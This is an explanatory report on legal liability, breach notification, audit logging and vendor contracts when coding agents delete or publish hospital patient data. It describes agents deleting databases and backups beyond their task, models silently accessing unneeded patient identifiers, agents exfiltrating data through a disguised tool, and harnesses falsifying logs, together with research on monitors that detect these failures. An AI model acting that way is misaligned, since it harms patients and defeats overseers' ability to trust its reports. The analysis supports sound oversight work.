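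HIPAA allows at most 60 days to give notice of a breach, and an organisation that has the facts sooner should not wait. In the Assured Imaging case, OCR alleged that the company had missed even that limit, and the company settled the whole investigation for $375,000. Security Boulevard notes that organisations often want to wait for a forensic report after a ransomware attack. They would be tempted to wait after an agent's mistake too, especially if nobody could explain the agent's behaviour. But an unfinished investigation is not a good excuse for delay, because the GDPR allows an organisation to report in stages and a HIPAA notice has to include the details only "to the extent possible".

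### When the clock starts if only the agent "knew"

Suppose the agent in event B ends its session with a message saying it has made the project public. The developer closes the window without reading it, and three weeks later a security researcher emails the contractor about the file.

Under HIPAA, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. It is treated as knowing what its workforce members and legal agents know or should have known. Software is probably neither, so the coding agent's message does not by itself start the time limit for reporting. Even if a court treated the program as a legal agent, the rule in the eCFR excludes the knowledge of "the person committing the breach", and the coding agent made the upload.

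Applying that exclusion to the developer creates a problem. If the agent is only a tool, the developer may be the person who committed the breach, and then the developer's own knowledge would not count either. The contractor's 60 days would instead start when a colleague knew or should have known of the breach. That would be no later than the researcher's email, but OCR could argue for an earlier date because a diligent contractor would have reviewed what its agents published, particularly after the reports of leaked screenshots on GitHub.

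The hospital's notification period may start later than the contractor's. If the contractor is independent, the hospital normally discovers the breach when the contractor reports it, so patients could wait up to 120 days to be told. If the contractor is the hospital's legal agent, HIPAA attributes the contractor's knowledge to the hospital, so both periods start at the same time. A hospital that closely directs the contractor's work therefore has less time to notify patients and more liability.

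The GDPR's 72 hours start when the hospital becomes aware of the breach. In its guidelines on breach notification, the EDPB interprets awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It normally treats the hospital as aware once its processor has told it. An unread message in a developer's terminal would not meet that standard, but regulators expect organisations to have measures to detect breaches. Article 33 contains no exclusion for the person who caused the breach, so once the developer understood what had happened, the contractor would have little excuse for delay in telling the hospital.

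### The EU's proposal to relax the deadline

The EU may loosen the GDPR's reporting rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the package would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator from 72 to 96 hours, limit notification to higher-risk breaches and introduce a common reporting template.

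Member states have broadly supported this. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the 96 hours and required notification only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk to people. Controllers would still have to document every breach. The draft would also require the EDPB to propose a list of circumstances likely to create a high risk, which could settle how the rule applies to deleted medical records.

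The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must notify. Each country would have its own reporting point instead of the single EU one the Commission wanted, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

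None of this is law yet. The Council cannot begin negotiations until the European Parliament has a position, and Parliament's talks are on hold. *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December update from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes the pause to a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Hospitals must still plan for the 72-hour reporting deadline. Pliauškaitė reported that the EDPB included a template in its 2026–27 work programme, so the template may arrive sooner.

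The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. Events A and B would probably both remain reportable, since they involve the total loss of medical records and the publication of diagnoses. But if an agent deletes a table of appointments and the hospital restores it the same afternoon, after a few patients have missed their visits, the hospital may have to report it under the current rules and probably would not under the proposal. Regulators would receive less paperwork but also fewer reports of small failures, which are most likely to show how often coding agents delete data.

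### OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case

These duties work best when the party that discovers a breach has a contract with the party that holds the records. In event B, the contractor has to tell the hospital, which has to tell the patients. OpenAI had no such contract with Services Australia when its agent entered the Medicare statistics portal.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. Information Age reports that OpenAI described the incident in the email as a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Government staff later worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

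OpenAI had no clear duty to report the incident. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold. OpenAI did not hold the portal's data before its agent entered, and the agent apparently retrieved no personal information. Services Australia did not know about the incident, so it could not report it.

HIPAA would have left the same gap if the agent had entered a US hospital's system and read patient records. OpenAI would have been neither a covered entity nor a business associate of that hospital, so the breach rules would not have required it to notify anyone. The hospital would have had to report the breach, but its 60-day deadline would not have started running until it knew, or should have known, about the breach. Even if OpenAI counted as a controller under the GDPR, it is unclear whether Article 33 would have required it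 to report a breach of another organization's security.

A fixed deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before the email. A 60-day limit would have run until 11 October, so OpenAI could have met it, although it might still have breached a duty to report without unreasonable delay. If counted from 12 August, neither rule would have affected the weeks between the June entry and OpenAI's discovery of it. To cover those weeks, a law would need to start the deadline when a diligent company would have known what its agent had done, as HIPAA does for contractors.

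## Can audit logs show what the agent did and who was at fault?

When an agent deletes a hospital's database (event A), the hospital's duty under HIPAA to notify patients may depend on whether the agent opened their records first. Nobody can learn that from the deleted database, so the contractor needs an audit log, which records who or what acted on which data, what they did, and when.

A good log can usually show which command ran and under whose login. Most logs are much weaker evidence of whether a person or an agent issued the command, and whether anyone approved it. Fault is even harder to determine from a log, because it depends on what the contractor and its suppliers should have done beforehand, and much of that is never logged.

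### What the law requires organisations to log

HIPAA requires organisations to keep logs and review them. Section 164.312(b), in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), also in eCFR, requires procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs, access reports and security incident reports. The contractor therefore has to log and review what a coding agent does in the hospital's database.

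The Security Rule does not list what a log entry must contain. It requires an organisation to keep certain documentation for six years, including its written account of a security incident and the outcome, but it is unclear whether this covers raw logs. The contractor might have to keep its report on event A for years after deleting the log it was based on.

*Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a security newsletter from OCR at HHS, advises organisations to protect their audit trails so that hackers or malicious insiders cannot hide what they did. A coding agent with full rights can destroy an audit trail by accident. If the contractor kept its logs on the volume that the agent deleted, it would lose the evidence along with the records.

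HHS's proposed overhaul of the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would more explicitly require organisations to deploy technology that records and identifies activity in their relevant systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the final rule is delayed and that HHS now lists it as a long-term action.

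No article of the GDPR specifies what a log must contain. But a hospital without usable logs may be unable to demonstrate its compliance, as Article 5(2) requires, or to meet the burden of proof it bears after a breach under C-340/21. Article 30 requires records of processing, but these describe purposes and categories of data in general terms, not individual commands.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is more specific, requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers and deployers must then keep the logs for at least six months. Database repair does not appear to count as a high-risk use, so an ordinary coding agent probably falls outside Article 12. An agent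 built into a regulated medical device could be covered.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require electronic health record systems to include a logging component that records who accessed a patient's data, when, and which categories of data. A coding agent is not a health record system, so this duty does not fall on its maker. An agent that connects directly to the underlying database may also bypass the logging component.

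| Law | Logging duty | Start date | Does it apply to a coding agent that repairs a records system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Record, examine and regularly review activity | In force | Yes, through the organisation that uses the agent |
| GDPR | Be able to demonstrate compliance, with no set log format | In force | Yes, through the organisation that uses the agent |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Probably not |
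| European Health Data Space | Health record systems must log access to patient data | March 2029 or March 2031, depending on the data | Only to the records system, not to the agent |

### Why ordinary logs do not identify the agent

A coding agent usually shares the developer's login, so an investigator with only the database's or cloud host's log would conclude that the developer deleted the data. The developer might then face discipline for a command that the agent chose. A developer who deleted a table by mistake could also blame the agent, and the contractor would struggle to prove otherwise. The timing of commands helps only a little, because ordinary scripts, like agents, can issue them faster than anyone types.

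Even a log that identifies the agent may contain only the final command. The instruction behind that command is in the harness's transcript, which may be on the developer's laptop, and the only record of an approval may be a click in the agent's interface. Suppose a security researcher finds the published test file of patient records (event B) two months after the upload. Claude Code normally keeps local transcripts for only 30 days, so the contractor might still know which login uploaded the file but no longer have the request that led to the upload.

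Hospitals often rely on the records application to log access, such as which clinician opened which chart. An agent with a database credential bypasses the application, so unless the database keeps its own log, the hospital may never learn which patients' records the agent read.

### A log entry for event A

An ordinary log might contain this invented entry for the deletion:

```
2026-11-12 14:07:31 UTC  user=dev-07  action=delete_volume  target=records-live  result=success
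```

The entry is accurate and may even satisfy the wording of section 164.312(b). But an investigator cannot tell from it whether developer 07 or the agent issued the command, what the task was, where the credential came from, whether anyone approved the deletion, or what happened to the backups.

A sufficient entry would combine records from several systems, all carrying the same session number.

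| Field | Entry | System that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | S-4182 | All of them |
| Actor | Coding agent 12, which developer 07 started at 13:51 | Login server |
| Versions | The harness, the model and the permission rules in force | Contractor's settings log |
| Task | Repair the fault in the appointment list | Contractor's ticket system |
| Instruction | Reference to the stored prompt, with a fingerprint of its text | Relay between harness and model |
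| Earlier access | 35 patient records opened at 14:02 | Database |
| Credential | Key 19, with full rights, issued for nightly backups | Cloud host |
| Command | Delete the volume "records-live" and its 14 backups, at 14:07:31 | Cloud host |
| Approval | No approval by a person; the harness's automatic check allowed the command | Approval server and harness |
| Result | All deletions completed | Cloud host |

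This entry would establish most of the facts, including that the developer asked for a repair, nobody approved the deletion, and the agent used a key issued for a different job. The 35 opened records could also trigger HIPAA's presumption of a breach.

The log entry is less informative about fault. It shows that the tool maker's automatic check allowed a destructive command, but not whether a careful company would have designed a better check or whether the model provider had seen the same behaviour in tests. A claimant would need the companies' internal records to find out.

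The case against the contractor depends much less on the session log, because a regulator could establish from the configuration alone that the agent had access to a powerful key. Zhao points out that a configuration can show what an agent was able to do, but only a record of the run can show what it did. Detailed logs matter more when the contractor wants a vendor to share the blame, or when a developer denies having issued the command.

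### Data that an agent reads but never mentions

An agent's final answer doesn't reliably show what data it looked at. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested this in *Accessed, never disclosed*, using medical AI agents, five language models and the records of 100 synthetic patients. The agents had one tool that returned direct identifiers, such as names and Social Security numbers, and two that returned only clinical information. Every identifier was a "canary", a made-up value the researchers could search for later.

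The researchers set nine tasks, including five that did not require identifiers, such as assessing kidney function or checking for drug interactions, and four that did, such as looking up a medical record number. In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from the results without calling any more. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the model had called the identifier tool but no canary appeared in the answer.

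The study included 374,000 trials, which varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the request. One set of instructions encouraged the model to gather everything, and the other three ranged from no privacy instruction to a strict institutional policy. The table covers only tasks that needed no identifiers, and it leaves out the trials that encouraged the model to gather everything.

| Model | Trials with an unnecessary identifier lookup | Trials with silent access |
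|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% with no privacy instruction, otherwise none | 0.5% with no privacy instruction, otherwise none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | None |

For the first three models, someone who read only the answers would have missed about half of the unnecessary lookups. Looking up identifiers did not clearly make the answers more complete.

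Most of the requests used wording meant to induce a lookup, so these percentages are not estimates for everyday use. With a plain request, the three models looked up identifiers unnecessarily in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the request claimed, without evidence, that all tool calls had approval, the range was 43% to 76%. Under the strict policy, silent access occurred only when the user tried to override the rules or claimed approval. An investigator would therefore want the developer's exact words as well as the agent's commands.

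The researchers tested a check that runs before each lookup. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strict policy were necessary. It blocked all the unnecessary ones and 0.6% of the necessary ones. This is close to a best case, because Claude received the same criterion that the researchers had used to label the tasks. The researchers also recommend that access logs record the purpose and task behind each tool call, although they did not test any hospital's logs.

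The agents answered clinical questions and did not repair software, so the figures do not apply directly to coding agents. The experiment also used a stricter test of necessity than HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. But it shows that a contractor cannot infer from a summary such as "fixed the appointment list" that its agent read no patient data.

### A log can be unaltered and still incomplete

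Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. This helps show whether entries were altered after the program wrote them, but not whether the program recorded everything that happened.

Zhao bases a method for checking claims about agents on this distinction. A claim such as "a person approves every deletion" is too vague to check. The organisation should name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The contractor could instead claim that, in November 2026, a signed-in person gave prior approval for every deletion by the agent on the live system, and that each approval named the volume. An auditor could then find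 the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

Besides completeness, Zhao sets conditions on coverage and authorisation. Coverage requires evidence that no action went unrecorded, such as a log that neither the agent nor its operators write. The cloud host's log could provide this evidence for deletions if every deletion passes through the host. Authorisation requires a recorded approval that covers the details of the action. In Zhao's worked example, an agent emails a document after a confirmation in its chat interface, but the firm's authorisation server has no matching approval. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under someone's account. Similarly, a developer's general permission to "run database commands" would not establish approval to delete the hospital's records.

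An audit log's integrity has to be checked separately from its completeness, because a log with valid signatures can still omit deletions. Suppose an agent makes two approved deletions and logs both. In a second case, it also makes a third, unapproved deletion and leaves it out of the log. The log and its valid signatures are the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only this log must reach the same verdict in both. A verdict of "supported" for the claim that every deletion was approved would therefore be wrong in the second case. Contradicting the claim is easier, because one proven deletion without an approval is enough, as long as the log of approvals is complete.

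When an agent and a person share a login, even an independent log may not show which of them acted. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor can't reach the right verdict on that email until another record identifies the sender.

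Zhao's examples are invented, and the method has not been tested in practice. The proof also assumes that the independent log is accurate. But *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the central claim on real coding agents. The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence, and the harness's chain of fingerprints was still valid every time.

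Logs can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, the logs from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, omitted tool calls that the model had requested and gave no sign that anything was missing. SWE-agent had rejected the model's replies, for instance because they contained several calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Even careful readers often fail to notice that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners and human volunteers a mix of clean logs and logs with one careful alteration each. One of the better AI examiners flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones, while the human panel flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. Checking the logs against an independent record worked much better. The researchers recorded the traffic between the harness and the model,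 and the processes the agent started, in a place the harness could not control. By comparing this record with the harness's log, they caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so a long session on a hospital system would be a harder test.

A contractor could use records from its cloud host and model provider as independent evidence. The researchers retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the independent record exactly. The host and provider are independent of the harness, but they might not be neutral in a dispute. After event A, both might be defending themselves against claims, much as Railway and PocketOS disagreed about who was to blame.

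### Checking an agent's data while it works

An audit after the event cannot bring back exposed records. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that monitors an agent's traffic in real time for violations of a privacy policy. Several language models first convert the written policy into rules that a program can check. The tool then looks for sensitive data in the traffic, checks each use against the rules, and displays or blocks violations.

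The researchers tested four agents, based on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek models, by asking them to search the web for a user's Social Security number or save it to a file. All four refused to enter the number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the GPT-4o agent still refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. When given a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers, AudAgent detected and blocked the attempts by all four.

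These are older models, so newer ones may behave differently. The disguised tool still matters for logging, because investigators need to know where the data went, and a log that recorded only the tool's name would have made the action look like a harmless file save.

AudAgent can act only on data it recognises. It found 75% of the sensitive items in 100 prompts involving personal data, and 52% in a harder set of 100 samples. Medical notes may well be harder to check, because a sentence about a patient's miscarriage has no fixed format, unlike a Social Security number. In the researchers' timing test, monitoring added at most about half a second per task, apart from a few seconds at start-up. A contractor could reasonably use such a tool as an extra safeguard, but patient data could still leave the system without triggering an alert.

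### The agent's "confession"

A language model can explain a deletion only from the transcript that the harness resends, so any gap in the transcript will carry over to the explanation. The model's admission of fault also lacks some of what gives a person's confession weight, because the model wasn't there, doesn't remember what happened and has nothing to lose by admitting it.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. An angry user who asks why the agent broke the rules can prompt an apology for breaking them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured answers that matched the user's stated views over true ones. Reasoning the model produced before the command is somewhat better evidence, because nobody had yet accused it of anything. But the researchers caution that such reasoning does not establish why a model made a decision, and they used it only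 as a secondary signal.

Readers tend to trust this material too much. In 14 of the runs where Dai and colleagues falsified the log, the harness added a sentence the model had not written. When they asked one AI examiner only what had happened, it quoted the added sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. It noticed the problem every time they asked directly whether the log was faithful. Across the main runs, examiners also overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

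An agent's explanation can still give investigators something to check. If the agent names the file where it found a key, they can look for the key there and compare it with the cloud host's log. They can't do the same with the PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed, which would be weak evidence against Cursor, Anthropic or PocketOS.

### Who bears the cost of missing or unread logs

Patients can be harmed when a hospital has no proper log. *I v. Finland* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a nurse with HIV who was a patient at the public hospital where she worked. In 1992 she began to suspect that colleagues had learned of her illness from her records, which staff not involved in her treatment could open. The hospital's system recorded only the five most recent times a file was opened, identified the working unit instead of the person, and deleted this information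 when the file was returned to the archive.

She sued the health authority in Finland and lost. The appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had unlawfully read her file. It also ordered her to pay the authority's legal costs.

In July 2008, more than 11 years after her first complaint, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The judges held that the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record keeping when they placed the burden of proof on her. She would have had a stronger case in those courts if the hospital had restricted access more tightly or kept a log of everyone who opened her file. The Court awarded her €8,000 for distress, €5,771.80 for the legal costs she had been ordered to reimburse, and €20,000 for her own costs.

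When a developer and a coding agent share a login, the log has much the same defect as one that names only a working unit. A patient whose diagnosis leaked after a repair could not prove who or what had read it. The ruling would help such a patient only indirectly, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not private contractors. It still strongly supports the principle that a hospital should not benefit from its own failure to keep logs.

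Audit logs are useful only if someone reads them. Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital system, paid $5.5 million to settle potential HIPAA violations, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 of the 115,143 people in the case. Memorial had failed to review its activity records regularly, although it had identified this danger in several risk analyses since 2007.

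The $5.5 million covered more than unread logs, because OCR also faulted Memorial for not reviewing and ending users' access. But the case suggests how OCR might treat a contractor that logged its agent's activity and never read the logs. Even a monthly review could have cut short the misuse at Memorial, which went on for a year, but slow reviews are less useful with a coding agent, which can publish a file in seconds. A contractor would need automatic alerts to have much chance of removing the file before strangers download it.

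### Patient data inside the logs

A fuller log creates a privacy problem. If an agent reads a patient's record, a complete transcript contains a copy of it, and so does any log of the traffic between harness and model. The contractor then has to protect another store of PHI that a hacker or a careless agent could expose. Dai and colleagues found that their independent record had to be slightly larger than the logs it checked, and the version they stored was almost three times as large. In a hospital, much of that extra material could be patient data.

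The contractor can reduce the risk by logging facts about the data instead of the data itself. The sample entry for event A gives the number of patient records the agent opened, but no names or diagnoses. The database log could hold internal record numbers, with the key to those numbers stored elsewhere, so that patients can be identified for a breach notice. Zhao similarly recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict in the independent record, and limiting who can access it and how long it is kept.

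Fingerprints of prompts and files also let an auditor confirm that a surviving copy is unaltered. But nobody can reconstruct a lost prompt from its fingerprint, and an attacker can sometimes recover a short identifier, such as a Social Security number, by trying every possible value.

Some evidence will be missing if the contractor collects as little patient data as possible. A hospital may want its model provider to retain no prompts, which protects patients but removes a copy that could expose a false or incomplete log. A sensible compromise is to keep the short log entries for years and the full transcripts for a few months, encrypted, in a store that neither the agent nor the developer can change. The contractor would still have to justify how long it keeps them, because the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it.

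## Who ends up paying under contracts, penalties and insurance

Even if good logs prove that the contractor was at fault for a deletion or leak, who bears the cost depends on the contracts between the parties, the penalties regulators choose, what patients can claim, and whether an insurer pays. Under the leading vendors' standard terms, the contractor and the hospital would usually bear nearly all of it.

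### What the two required contracts contain

Under section 164.504(e) of the HIPAA rules, a BAA must list the permitted uses and disclosures of PHI and rule out all others. The business associate must promise to safeguard the data, report breaches and security incidents, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must also help patients see and correct their records, make its books and records available to HHS, and return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. The other party must be able to end the contract over a serious violation.

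A data processing agreement under Article 28 of the GDPR is similar. It describes the processing, its purpose and the kinds of data involved. The processor promises to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, help with breach reports and patients' requests, allow audits, and delete or return the data afterwards. OpenAI (2025) includes such an agreement in its standard business contract. If the contractor uses a model provider as a further processor and the provider fails in its duties, the contractor remains fully liable to the hospital under Article 28(4).

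Neither law requires an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. A BAA can meet every HIPAA requirement without one. The parties also decide whether to cap liability or require insurance.

In the BAA it published in November 2024, for example, OpenAI promises to report incidents promptly and to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm from its own violations, but not to reimburse the customer for the cost of notifying patients. The customer also agrees that all the PHI it transmits is the minimum OpenAI needs. If a coding agent sends a whole table of patients to fix one appointment, the contractor has already agreed that OpenAI needed the whole table. This clause does not bind OCR, but the contractor would find it harder to blame OpenAI.

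### Which features a BAA covers

Getting a BAA is now quick. Anthropic lets eligible enterprise customers accept one with a click, and OpenAI has a similar online process for customers with an established history of using its API. A contractor that accepts a BAA this way gets the vendor's standard wording, so it still needs to check which features the BAA covers.

| How the developer uses the agent | Does the vendor's BAA cover it? |
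|---|---|
| Claude Code in the terminal, with an enterprise account and Anthropic's HIPAA configuration | Yes |
| Claude Code in the VS Code or JetBrains editors | No |
| Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Not Anthropic's BAA |
| Outside tools connected to Claude Code | No |
| Codex on the developer's computer, with an eligible account | Yes, for data that OpenAI processes |
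| Codex in the cloud | OpenAI's documents conflict |
| Cursor | No, because the standard terms ban PHI |

A developer can lose coverage without noticing by opening a project in an editor instead of the terminal. The editor versions of Claude Code are not covered, but they are available by default even in an organisation with the HIPAA configuration. Anthropic tells administrators to warn staff to keep PHI out of such features.

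Anthropic's BAA can cover features that are risky to use. For example, it covers a mode in which Claude Code skips permission checks, and Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow that mode. A contractor could therefore comply with the BAA and still let the agent delete a database without asking anyone.

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* states that the BAA protects PHI that Codex sends to OpenAI once it is there. The BAA does not apply to what Codex does on the customer's own machines or to outside services it reaches on the customer's behalf. The main damage would therefore fall outside the BAA in both event A, where the agent deletes a database at a cloud host, and event B, where it uploads patient records to a public code site.

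The same page lists the cloud version of Codex as covered, but OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), dated 9 July, excludes it. The page is newer, but the guide is part of the BAA. A contractor should get written confirmation from OpenAI before sending patient data to the cloud version. The guide also makes the customer responsible for backups, recovery and monitoring users.

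### Who answers for the agent's actions

All three vendors place responsibility for the agent's actions on the customer. Cursor (now called Grok Build on its website) has a feature that runs code without manual review. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers Cursor's business customers, a customer that turns this feature on assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss, and must provide its own safeguards, testing and monitoring. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor's terms for individual users gained similar language about AI suggestions in June 2025.

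Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging where a person should review the model's output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further for "dots and related agentic features", making the customer responsible for their actions and for suitable oversight. It is unclear whether this clause applies to Codex, which has its own section in those terms. OpenAI's general business contract would have much the same effect, because it makes customers solely responsible for how they use the output.

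These clauses bind only the vendor and its customer, so a patient or regulator can still pursue the vendor if the law allows it. The clauses matter most when the contractor has paid for the damage and wants some of the money back.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. An exclusion rules out claims for a type of loss, so the claimant recovers nothing for it even if the cap is high.

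| Contract | Most the vendor pays | Treatment of lost data |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, for business customers | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Excludes it, whether the loss is direct or indirect |
| Cursor, for other users | Fees paid in the previous 6 months, or $100 if that is more | Excludes indirect and intangible losses |
| Anthropic's commercial terms | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Lists it among excluded indirect losses |
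| OpenAI's business contract (May 2025 version) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Excludes indirect losses without naming data |
| OpenAI's healthcare addendum (November 2024 version) | $1 million, or three times 12 months' fees if that is more | Lists it among excluded indirect losses, with exceptions |

A contract's wording on lost data could decide the outcome of event A. Under Cursor's business contract, the contractor would probably recover nothing for the deleted records. Under Anthropic's terms, the contractor could argue that the records were a direct loss and that the terms exclude only indirect losses. OpenAI lifts its exclusion of indirect losses if it breaches its security commitments, but the cap still applies.

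Anysphere and OpenAI remove their liability caps for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but a contractor would struggle to prove either from one bad command. Anthropic's terms do not list such an exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits, and courts often refuse to enforce a cap in cases of deliberate or extreme misconduct.

The indemnities mostly protect the vendors. All three companies promise to cover their business customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, but none makes a similar promise about patients' claims over lost or published records.

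The customer's promises are broader. Anthropic's terms require the customer to defend Anthropic against outside claims related to data the customer supplies, except to the extent that Anthropic's own violations caused the claim. OpenAI has a similar clause, and the caps do not limit these promises. If patients in event B sued the model provider because their records had passed through its model, the provider could ask the contractor to pay for its defence.

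Cursor's terms also put contractors that work for hospitals at risk. The terms forbid customers from sending HIPAA-regulated data, and the liability cap does not protect a customer that breaks this rule. A developer can break it by accident, because if the agent opens a patient table while debugging, the harness sends the contents to Anysphere with the next request. The contractor could then owe Anysphere an unlimited amount, while Anysphere's own liability would normally be capped at a year's fees.

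### A worked example

Suppose the contractor in event A pays $40 a month for each of its 25 developers to use a coding agent, or $12,000 a year in total. Losing the hospital's database costs $2 million in recovery work, legal fees and cancelled appointments. These figures are invented, but $2 million is plausible. The Australian law firm JWS cites IBM's 2025 estimate that a data breach costs $4.44 million on average worldwide, although that average includes larger breaches too.

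If the tool maker caps its liability at a year's fees, it pays at most $12,000 and its customer bears at least $1,988,000. The next table applies other caps to the same loss, assuming the tool maker is at fault and the contract does not exclude the loss.

| Cap | Tool maker pays at most | Left with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees | $6,000 | $1,994,000 |
| Twelve months' fees | $12,000 | $1,988,000 |
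| Three times annual fees | $36,000 | $1,964,000 |
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed cap of $5 million | $2,000,000 | Nothing |

The contractor may have capped its own liability too. If the hospital suffers the whole loss and its contract limits the contractor's liability to $500,000, the hospital recovers that amount and bears the other $1.5 million. The contractor gets $12,000 back from the tool maker and bears $488,000. The tool maker pays 0.6% of the loss, even if a fault in its product was the main cause.

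OpenAI's healthcare addendum has a $1 million cap, much higher than the cap in its ordinary contract. The higher cap would help less than it seems to in event A, because the addendum covers PHI in OpenAI's hands and the deletion took place at the cloud host. It would matter more if OpenAI's own systems leaked the records that the agent had sent in prompts.

### What customers can negotiate

Large buyers of software often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data incidents. To recover the full $2 million in the example, the contractor would need a cap of about 167 times its annual fees. It would also have to remove any exclusion for lost data, because a higher cap doesn't help if the contract excludes the only loss that occurred.

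A vendor has good reason to refuse full liability. If more than 0.6% of customers of this size suffered a $2 million loss in a year, covering those losses would take more than the vendor's entire revenue from customers of this size. It could charge more, but it would have as much trouble as an insurer in setting a fair price.

The contractor in the example has little bargaining power with a company it pays $12,000 a year. A hospital chain that spends millions may have more. The chain could buy the coding tool itself on better terms and require its contractors to use it, though it would then have more control over their work and perhaps more legal responsibility for it.

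Some negotiation is meant to clarify the contract rather than to shift costs. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises health care organisations to check that their BAAs expressly permit access by everyone involved in running an AI system, including subcontractors and hosting providers. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* warns that some vendors of AI note-taking tools offer no compliant BAA, or disclaim indemnity so broadly that they have almost no liability. Coding agents are a different product, but a hospital should check their vendors' contracts for the same problems.

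### Penalties under HIPAA

HIPAA penalties depend on how much the organisation was to blame. Section 160.404 sets the amounts below, before adjustment for inflation. The yearly ceiling applies to violations of the same requirement. In 2019, HHS announced that it would use lower ceilings for the less serious categories.

| Degree of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly ceiling in the rule | Yearly ceiling under the 2019 policy |
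|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $100 to $50,000 | $1.5 million | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,000 to $50,000 | $1.5 million | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 to $50,000 | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | At least $50,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts by more than 40%, so the highest yearly ceiling is now over $2.1 million.

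HHS expects to count one violation for each person affected by an unlawful disclosure, which would mean 1,200 violations in Event B. If the contractor had reasonable cause, the minimum penalty would be $1.2 million before inflation, but the 2019 policy would reduce it to $100,000. OCR could add separate penalties for other failures, such as a missing risk analysis, each with its own ceiling. A contractor that knew its agents were handling real patient records and did nothing would risk the much higher penalties for wilful neglect.

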